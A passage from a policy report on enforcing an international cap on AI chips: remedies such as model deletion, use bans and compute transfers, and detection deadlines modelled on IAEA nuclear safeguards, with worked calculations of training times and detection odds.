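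The FTC may be moving away from deletion. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people regard deletion as one of "the more extreme measures", according to Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*. They add that a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy didn't require deletion either, though it had been a common remedy under the previous chair, Lina Khan, in settlements with companies such as Amazon and General Motors. Everalbum and WW agreed to their orders, so no court ruled in either case on whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that refused.

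### Applying deletion to undeclared chips

The same reasoning could apply under a cap, with illegal computing power in place of illegal data. An enforcer would first have to show that a model came from undeclared chips, since the firm could say it had used declared ones. The draft treaty would help, because operators of declared chips would report their workloads and inspectors could rerun some of them. If a model needed far more computing power than the firm's records show, the rest must have come from somewhere else.

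If a firm used both declared and undeclared chips to train the same model, deleting the whole model would destroy legal work too. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) addresses a similar problem with data. It describes a model that averages many smaller ones, each trained on a different part of the data, so that its owner can remove one part by dropping one small model. The equivalent for chips would be to go back to the last copy saved before the firm added the undeclared chips. Developers often save such copies, and the technical body could request them for any training run it monitors.

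Machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model, is less suitable because undeclared chips contribute to everything the model learned while they were running. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) describes unlearning as a possible alternative to deleting a whole model when the problem is a specific set of data.

### Checking that no copy survives

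WW had to confirm its deletions in a sworn statement. Rival governments would be unlikely to accept such a statement from each other, and they would struggle to find better evidence. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can watch a firm delete the copies it shows them, but they can't prove that no others exist.

Technical audits don't solve this problem. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) examines how to verify that a model has forgotten particular records. An auditor may need copies of the model from before and after the deletion, which a regulator might have but an ordinary customer wouldn't. Even then, a model can seem to have forgotten the records because its owner has damaged it overall. When a firm has to delete a whole model, the auditor has no second version to test, and a hidden copy gives no sign until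 someone uses it.

Running a one-terabyte copy of the model takes at least 13 H100s, since each has 80 gigabytes of memory. The draft treaty allows up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so someone could run the model unnoticed on a legal cluster. A cluster that small could serve a research team or an intelligence unit, but not millions of customers.

Keeping a copy is a continuing violation, so the fine follows the same g/λ rule as for a plant that keeps producing, provided the firm pays on discovery. The fine must be at least the firm's yearly gain (g) divided by the yearly detection rate (λ). If a hidden copy is worth $200 million a year to the firm and the detection rate is 0.1, that is $2 billion. The FTC's announcement of the Everalbum settlement gave a maximum penalty of $43,280 for each later violation of the order. A chip agreement would need much larger penalties,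 perhaps backed by a bond that the firm gets back only if no copy is found for ten years. Rewarding employees who report hidden copies would raise the detection rate.

### Barring the use of a model

Members could also ban all use of the model. This would remove most of its commercial value even if copies survived, because a service with many customers needs many chips, and inspectors can look for the model in declared data centres. Small, private uses would continue. Scher and colleagues warn that checking what an existing model is doing is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

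If a violator publishes the model, deletion and a ban will have little effect. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using models whose parameters are already public, though they think governments can still prevent large modifications. A firm that expects a deletion order might therefore publish its model out of spite, or threaten to do so in negotiations. Publishing it after an investigation begins should be a separate violation, with a penalty for the managers responsible. Inspectors should also secure the known copies before they announce anything.

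A ban would also hurt customers who did nothing wrong. For instance, a hospital may rely on the model for its records without knowing which chips trained it. Unless the model is dangerous, the agreement could give customers three months to change suppliers. During that time, the service would run in a monitored data centre and the firm would receive only its running costs, so it would have no reason to prolong the transition.

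Governments may also be reluctant to ban useful AI products. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, after a commissioner had objected to banning products with lawful uses over possible misuse. In its AI Action Plan, the US government also directs the FTC to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. A chip agreement would avoid some of this argument if members accepted the remedy before they knew whose model it would affect.

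### Knowledge that nobody can return

Research results are even harder to take back than models. A covert project might discover how to train equally capable models with a third of the usual computing power, which is about a year's progress at the historical rate Scher and colleagues cite. Even if inspectors seized all the chips and deleted all the models, the researchers would still know the method.

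The other members would have to adapt to that knowledge. With the new method, about five H100s could do what 16 did before, so the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall to about five to give the same protection. The members would need to know what the project had discovered, which is a good reason to reduce the penalties for a violator that discloses its results in full to the technical body. Publishing the results would remove the violator's lead but give everyone else the method.

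The draft treaty provides for interviews with AI researchers and monitoring of where they work, which could reveal whether members of the project continue it elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers and that only hundreds are critical, so close monitoring of one project's staff seems practical. They also mention the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. Paying the project's researchers to do other work may cost less than searching for another secret project, though it might seem like a reward for cheating.

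### Giving other members more computing power

If a state refuses to give up its model, the other members could try to cancel its lead by increasing their own computing power. Suppose the state ran 100,000 covert chips for two years. One rival could match this by running 100,000 extra chips for two years. But if five members each did so, they would need 500,000 extra chips, and the remedy would weaken the cap five times as much as the violation did.

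Moving part of the violator's legal allowance to the other members would avoid this. With a single rival, moving 100,000 chip-years is enough to close a gap of 200,000, because the violator loses as much as the rival gains. If n members share the transfer equally, the amount to move is

200,000 × n / (n + 1),

or 160,000 chip-years with four members. This calculation is original to this report. World computing power stays at the level the cap allows while the transfer takes place, and inspectors can check it because all the chips involved are in declared facilities. It only works if the violator has enough declared chips and lets others control them, so the agreement could instead deduct the chips from its next production quota.

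Compensating rivals with enough chips to match the violator's computing power doesn't guarantee them equal capability, because the violator used its extra chips first and may already have gained a military advantage. Under the draft treaty, rivals also couldn't legally use the extra chips to train a comparable model, because the limit on large training runs applies to everyone. Compensation therefore suits an agreement meant to preserve a balance between countries better than one meant to halt AI progress. It also gives the other members a reason to want a guilty verdict, so the panel that decides should be independent of any country that would receive chips.

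### Leaving the cheater a reason to stop

A firm that expects to lose its chips, its models and its licence whatever it does has no reason to abandon a training run halfway. If the run needs another six months and λ is 0.5, the firm has a 78% chance of finishing before inspectors find it. The penalty for finishing must therefore be larger than the penalty for stopping. If the finished model would be worth an extra $1 billion to the firm and the multiplier is 1.7, the difference must be at least $1.7 billion.

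For instance, a firm that stops and reports itself before finishing the run could pay for the computing power it used, with the multiplier, but keep its licence and declared chips. A firm that finishes could also lose its licence and declared chips. Both should have to surrender the model, because otherwise a firm could stop just before the end and keep a model nearly as good as the finished one.

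The draft treaty takes a similar approach to states. Its most severe response, protective actions, can include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities. A country that takes such action must say publicly what would end it, and must stop once the violator has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips. The violator can therefore end the attacks by complying, though a state that is weeks from finishing its model may prefer to rush to complete it.

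### Which base suits which cheater

A fine on a firm that sells covert chips should be based on its profit. The fine should be that profit times a multiplier, with a margin for mistakes, or more simply a multiple of the sale price. Adding the harm the chips cause to the calculation would make the case harder to decide and wouldn't deter the seller much more. Inspectors still need to seize the chips from the buyers, since fining the seller doesn't stop anyone from using them.

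A firm that runs its own covert chips should lose both the profit and the capability it gained. It should pay at least the market rent for the computing power it used, times a multiplier, or its actual profit if that is higher. It should also have to delete the models it trained and lose the right to offer them commercially. Deletion alone would be too weak, because a firm could run the chips for years and lose only a model that was already out of date. The financial and capability penalties together should deter most commercial users, who need customers and so can't keep a model entirely secret.

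Penalties against a state should take back capability rather than profits. Losing chips and production quota would set back its AI programme in a way that a fine wouldn't, and transferring the quota to its rivals would reduce any lead it had gained. But no remedy can reliably take a model away from a government determined to keep it, so the other members would have to find the chips before the state used them to train one.

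## Setting a deadline for detection when capability cannot be taken back

If inspectors find covert chips only after a state has trained a model on them, no penalty can reliably take the model away. An agreement can instead aim to stop the project before the model exists. That works if

detection lag + response time < conversion time.

Conversion time is how long a violator needs to turn undeclared chips into an AI capability that it would keep even if it lost the chips. Response time runs from discovery until the violator can no longer use the chips, for instance because inspectors have seized them. A fine imposed three years after discovery can still deter violations, but seizing the chips three months after discovery may be too late to keep the violator from gaining the capability.

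### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency has used a similar condition since the 1970s. Its standard agreement with states aims at the "timely detection" of any diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a group of technical advisers put numbers on these terms in 1977 and called the numbers provisional guidelines, not requirements.

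A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during processing. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). For less enriched uranium, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, about the amount in 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Conversion time, in the nuclear sense, is the time needed to turn the material into finished metal weapon parts. The goals in the table's last column come from the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001).

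| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or chemical compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals differ because some materials need more work than others to make a weapon. Metal needs only casting and machining. Plutonium in irradiated fuel must first be separated, which takes special equipment because the fuel is so radioactive. Low-enriched uranium has to go back through an enrichment plant. Inspectors therefore check the first two kinds most often. They can check less often in a state where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

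The conversion times assume that the violator has already built every necessary plant, tested the processes on dummy parts, and finished the non-nuclear components of the bomb. They leave out transport and final assembly. This is a cautious way to set a deadline, because inspectors can rarely tell how much a state has prepared in secret.

The agency also distinguishes between a state that takes a significant quantity all at once and one that takes a little at a time. Frequent checks are meant to catch sudden theft, while a full accounting of the material, usually done once a year, is meant to catch gradual theft. According to FDD (2017), a think tank in Washington, the agency has put more weight on the yearly accounting than on timeliness when judging its own performance.

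Cochran accepts the shortest conversion time as realistic, since Los Alamos seems to have made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he is puzzled that the detection goal for the same material is a month. A state that started the day after an inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the next one. Cochran thinks even detection within a week would leave too little time for diplomacy, because the agency's staff could not finish their report to its governing board, let alone get the matter to the UN Security Council. The nuclear system therefore does not meet the condition at the start of this section for the most dangerous material. It comes closer for irradiated fuel and uranium that still needs enrichment, because a violator would have months of work ahead.

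### How well nuclear inspection has worked

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no case in about 50 years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under the International Atomic Energy Agency's comprehensive safeguards agreements.

Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under these agreements, and the inspectors didn't notice. Iraq ran part of its weapons programme in buildings next to the ones they were visiting. Iraq came close to building a bomb, and the agency learned this only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991. The people who negotiated the inspection system had assumed that national intelligence agencies would find secret plants, that most states could not master the whole production process, and that governments would never let inspectors roam more widely.

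After 1991 the agency began to use powers it had neglected, such as taking environmental samples and demanding the designs of new plants earlier. It also negotiated Additional Protocols, which give inspectors access to many more places. No state is known to have built a secret plant for producing weapons material while one of these protocols was in force, but that record is shorter and the protocols have had few real tests. While a protocol applied in Iran, samples from three sites revealed undeclared nuclear work, but it is unclear how long after the work took place. Inspectors can also be slow to reach conclusions. For 2021, the agency reported that it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement had undeclared material or activities.

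A detection deadline therefore means little at a site that inspectors don't know about. That is moderately encouraging for a chip cap if Koopmanschap and Barten are right that covert production would, for now, have to happen at declared plants, which inspectors would know about. But hidden data centres are more like Iraq's secret buildings, so it would be unwise to set a deadline that inspectors can meet only by finding one.

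### How long conversion takes for chips

Undeclared chips go through packaging, installation and training before they yield a capability that outlasts them. Training is the easiest stage to calculate. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second with the 16-bit numbers common in training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. For 100,000 H100-equivalents, this gives

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second.

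Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the chips would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in that time. This is 300 times the limit of 10^24 for a single training run in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The chips would pass that limit in seven hours. (The three hours calculated earlier rest on the higher efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume.)

The covert run would also be large by recent standards. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, so the covert run would be 60 to 80 times larger. But it might not match the frontier. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the leading American training runs at around 100,000 GPUs, citing xAI's site in Memphis, with companies moving towards clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. A 90-day run on one of those larger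 clusters, using chips of the same speed, would be three to five times the size of the covert one.

The next table shows the training time for several targets, at the same 40% efficiency.

| Operations in the run | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (the draft treaty's limit) | 3 days | 7 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 4 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-R1) | 12 days | 28 hours | 6 hours |
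| 3 × 10^26 | 2.4 years | 87 days | 17 days |
| 10^27 | 7.9 years | 9.5 months | 58 days |

There is less evidence on how long packaging and installation take. This report assumes one month for packaging and testing and two months for installation. Installation could take much longer if the violator had to put up a building first, but the nuclear agency's cautious approach would be to assume that the building, power supply and training software are already in place. Power, at least, might not hold a state back. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* concludes that a US national project could find 7.4 gigawatts without much difficulty and would run short of chips first. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs only about a tenth of a gigawatt, although a secret project would have to get it without attracting attention.

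With these assumptions, the time a violator still needs depends on how far the chips have come, much as it does for nuclear material.

| What the violator has | Time left to reach 10^24 | Time left to reach 3 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers at the start of processing | 6 months | 9 months |
| Finished logic dies and memory | 3 months | 6 months |
| Packaged chips | 2 months | 5 months |
| Chips installed in a data centre | 7 hours | 3 months |

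To prevent any training run above the draft treaty's limit, members would have to find the chips before installation, because the chips could reach that limit in seven hours. This deadline may be stricter than necessary, since dozens of models had already passed the limit by mid-2025. A deadline based on 3 × 10^26 FLOP would protect against a more serious gain in capability and give inspectors three more months.

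A plant that diverted 2,000 chips a month would take more than four years to collect 100,000, and each month's diversion might be too small to notice in a quick check. To catch such slow diversion, inspectors would also need a yearly balance of wafers, memory and finished chips, as in the nuclear system. They would have one advantage over nuclear inspectors, because chips can be counted one by one. A large reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, handles so much material that, by Cochran's figures, ordinary measurement error can hide a significant quantity every month or so.

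### How fast inspectors would have to be

Let W be the warning window, which is the conversion time minus the response time. At a constant detection rate (λ), the chance that inspectors discover the chips in time is

1 − e^(−λW).

If the members need one month to respond, they have two months to detect a violator who starts with unpackaged dies and aims for 10^24 operations, and five months to detect one who aims for 3 × 10^26. The figures below are original to this report.

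| λ (average lag) | Chance of discovery within 2 months | Chance within 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (6.7 years) | 2% | 6% |
| 0.5 (2 years) | 8% | 19% |
| 1 (1 year) | 15% | 34% |
| 5.5 (66 days) | 60% | 90% |

Detection rates high enough to support a fine are far too low here. At a λ of 1, the upper end of the range used for penalties, two out of three violators would finish the larger run before the members could stop them. Even if discovery took five months on average, the chance of discovery within the five-month window would be only 63%, because many discoveries take longer than average.

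The nuclear agency counts a detection probability of 90% as high. To reach that within five months, inspectors visiting a plant monthly would need a 37% chance of finding the violation on each visit. Inspectors visiting quarterly might make only one visit in that time, and would then need a 90% chance of finding it. For the two-month window, monthly visits would each need a 68% chance, and quarterly visits could miss the window altogether. Monthly checks of wafers against memory deliveries therefore look like the minimum, and continuous records would be better.

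Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. The agency usually accepts a false alarm rate of at most 5% when it tests a plant's accounts. If inspectors checked 20 chip plants every month at that rate, they would get about one false alarm a month. Requiring two independent checks to both show a mismatch would cut this to one every 20 months, but if each check caught 90% of violations, the pair would catch only 81%. Since a single mismatch is weak evidence, the automatic response should be mild, such as the hold on shipments described earlier, which keeps unpackaged or uninstalled chips from going any further.

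The one-month response is optimistic, because the draft treaty's consensus rule could delay it, especially if the violator had a seat on the Executive Council. If the response took four months, the five-month window would shrink to two. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that detecting a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Daley wants chips to report on their use during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and consequences that the parties have agreed on in advance. The reporting would do little against secretly made chips, since the violator could leave the mechanism out. The other two measures would still shorten the response.

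### Better algorithms shorten the deadline

Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which training an equally capable model takes roughly a third as much computing power each year as the year before. If that continues, the 87-day training run would shrink to 29 days after one year and 10 days after two. Total conversion time would fall more slowly, from about six months to four, then to a little over three, because packaging and installation would take as long as before. Those two stages would soon make up nearly all of that time.

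A violator could also use the better algorithms to train the same model with fewer chips, which would be easier to hide. A model that took 100,000 chips 90 days to train would need about 33,000 chips a year later and 11,000 the year after. The last figure is close to the size of the smallest data centres that satellites can reliably find. So the members would have to lower the number of chips that counts as a significant quantity every year or two. Otherwise, their inspectors would be looking for violations much larger than the ones that mattered.

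People disagree about how far better algorithms could reduce the computing power needed to train a dangerous AI. In an online discussion of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, one participant expected researchers to find a learning algorithm so efficient that limits on large data centres would no longer prevent a catastrophe. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of computing power, which would leave small projects far behind. No one in the discussion offered data to settle the question. Astral Codex Ten accepts that chips and algorithms will keep improving. It argues that once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university department's hardware, two countries that distrust each other can no longer rely on inspections, because either could be hiding a few scattered machines.

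An agreement that restricted research on algorithms would slow this down. Plan A restricts that research and lets declared computing power grow instead. *Additional research for Plan A* explains that this is because discoveries can leak to a secret project, while chips cannot. The post also mentions Tom Davidson's objection that the extra chips are "dry tinder", which their owners could quickly use for dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. A production cap avoids that risk, but any hidden stock would then no longer shrink as a share of the total.

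### When a small share of the world's chips buys time

Plan A aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In Plan A's scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in early 2029, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million. About half of the declared chips go to AI research and development, so the declared researchers have some 200 times as much computing power as the covert ones.

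500,000 chips could finish a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations in 17 days. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project thinks a hidden stock of 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. The two estimates are for different capabilities. Training one large model takes weeks, while overtaking everyone else with a fraction of their resources takes many years of research, assuming that their discoveries don't leak.

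If only the second capability matters, inspectors have plenty of time. In a ten-year window, they would discover 78% of such projects even at a λ of 0.15, and more than 99% at 0.5. At the lower value, the members would still have to decide whether they could accept missing the other 22%.

This reassurance depends on whether other projects keep advancing. In Plan A, declared projects do so under supervision, so a covert project has to catch up with them as they improve. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would stop all large training runs, so a violator would only have to pass a fixed limit, and its share of the world's chips would hardly matter. A production cap combined with a ban on large runs would therefore need the short deadline, measured in months.

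According to *Additional research for Plan A*, covert projects are much more worrying if an agreement begins after AI systems have started to speed up AI research substantially. The covert researchers would presumably have those systems too, and could use them to make up for some of their missing chips. All these estimates come from a model, not from observed projects.

### What happens after detection

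Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought governments paid too much attention to detecting violations and too little to what would follow. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He developed the argument in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) quotes at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*. A state that expects to discourage, evade or absorb the response won't be deterred, however good the inspections are.

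Iklé divided military responses into restorative and punitive ones. A restorative response brings back the balance that would have existed without the agreement. He doubted that this deters much, because the violator gains if it escapes notice and loses nothing if it is caught. Giving rivals enough computing power to cancel a violator's lead has the same weakness, as does disgorgement alone. A punitive response leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied. Iklé warned that the countries imposing it would have to pay for more weapons and risk a more intense arms race. Under a chip cap, the equivalent might be a long cut in the violator's quota, which would also hurt its trading partners.

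North Korea shows that early detection can fail to stop a weapons program. The first inspections under its safeguards agreement found that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Years of diplomacy followed, and in 2001 Roberts reported that an American negotiator credited sanctions with influencing the North Korean leadership. Although the inspectors had met the deadline for detection, governments couldn't agree on a response that worked, and the country later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.

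Roberts adds two reasons why a response may be slow. In an agreement with many members, a violation may threaten only a few of them, and the rest may see little reason to help enforce the agreement. Middle Eastern states, for instance, showed limited interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states in Iraq's. Governments may also distrust the evidence. After the United States failed to convince its allies in the 1980s that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons, many of them doubted later American accusations. Governments would probably accept evidence from a jointly run chip count more readily than a secret intelligence report.

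#### Whether late discovery can still deter

One could object that none of this requires a deadline, because a severe enough punishment might deter a state that expects discovery in three years, even if it could finish a model in six months. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) treats deterrence as depending on both the probability of detection and the value of the violation to the violator. Inspections can reduce that value without finding anything, for example by forcing a state to scatter its chips over small sites where they are less useful.

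The nuclear record gives some support to the view that detection can deter even when it comes late. Inspectors aim to detect diversion within one month, which is too slow for material that a state can turn into bomb parts in ten days. Yet no state is known to have tried to take a significant quantity from a declared site. Fear of the consequences of discovery may be part of the reason. But several of the states that wanted weapons chose secret sites, where they expected not to be discovered, and most of the others may never have wanted a bomb.

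The main difficulty is that the capability itself may protect the violator from punishment. Suppose a state discounts the future at 30% a year and expects to be discovered with certainty after three years. To deter it, a penalty imposed immediately on discovery has to be about 2.5 times the value of the capability. If the state thinks there is an 80% chance that other states will dare to impose the penalty, it has to be 3.1 times the value. If the state expects its new AI system to give it such an advantage in cyberattacks or weapons that this chance drops to 20%, the penalty has to be 12 times the value, and it is hard to think of one that large that other states would be willing to impose.

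Severe penalties are therefore worth adding to a detection deadline, mainly to deter violators whose new capability would not frighten anyone. When the capability could change the military balance, penalties are a poor substitute for the deadline.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The nuclear agency's conversion times are the same in its 2001 and 2022 glossaries, since melting and machining metal takes about as long as it used to. A table of conversion times for chips could be out of date within a year, so an agreement would need a technical body with the authority to revise the table. If every revision needed new negotiations, the deadlines would soon be too long.

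The International Atomic Energy Agency's "significant quantity" of plutonium reflects a real threshold, even if critics such as Cochran think the agency has set it about eight times too high. A state with half the plutonium needed for a bomb can't build one by taking twice as long, whereas a state with half the chips can train the same model in roughly twice the time. Negotiators of a chip agreement would therefore have to choose a number of chips and a deadline together, and physics doesn't determine either.

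Negotiators would fill that gap with political judgments. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each government based its number on how much uncertainty it could accept rather than on seismology, and they ended up with a treaty that left out underground tests. Negotiators arguing over monthly or quarterly visits to chip plants could get stuck in the same way.

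Legitimate use is also harder to separate from forbidden use. *Dual Use Deception* argues that the harder it is to tell a military technology from its civilian counterpart, the more monitoring states need to detect violations. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, but the same cluster of AI chips can serve a hospital and a weapons laboratory on the same day. Closer monitoring may also reveal commercial and military secrets. Daley expects a cycle in which states that fear spying restrict access, which makes other states more suspicious and leads them to demand more access. This is another reason to set the deadline at the chip plant, where inspectors can count wafers, memory and finished chips without learning what anyone intends to compute.

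Late discovery is also harder to remedy with AI than with nuclear weapons. If inspectors find a nuclear bomb, its owner can give it up, and the scarce material in it would be hard to replace. But an owner who hands over a trained model may still have copies.

Finally, a chip cap would have to bind its most powerful enforcers, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons while they help enforce the rules on everyone else. The United States and China would be the most likely to cheat on a large scale and the only countries strong enough to stop each other. A closer precedent is the Cold War arms treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other directly. A side's last resort against cheating was to leave the treaty, as the United States did after accusing Russia of testing a forbidden missile. Leaving a chip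 cap would free the injured side to build more chips, but that side could take years to catch up with a rival that had already trained its model.
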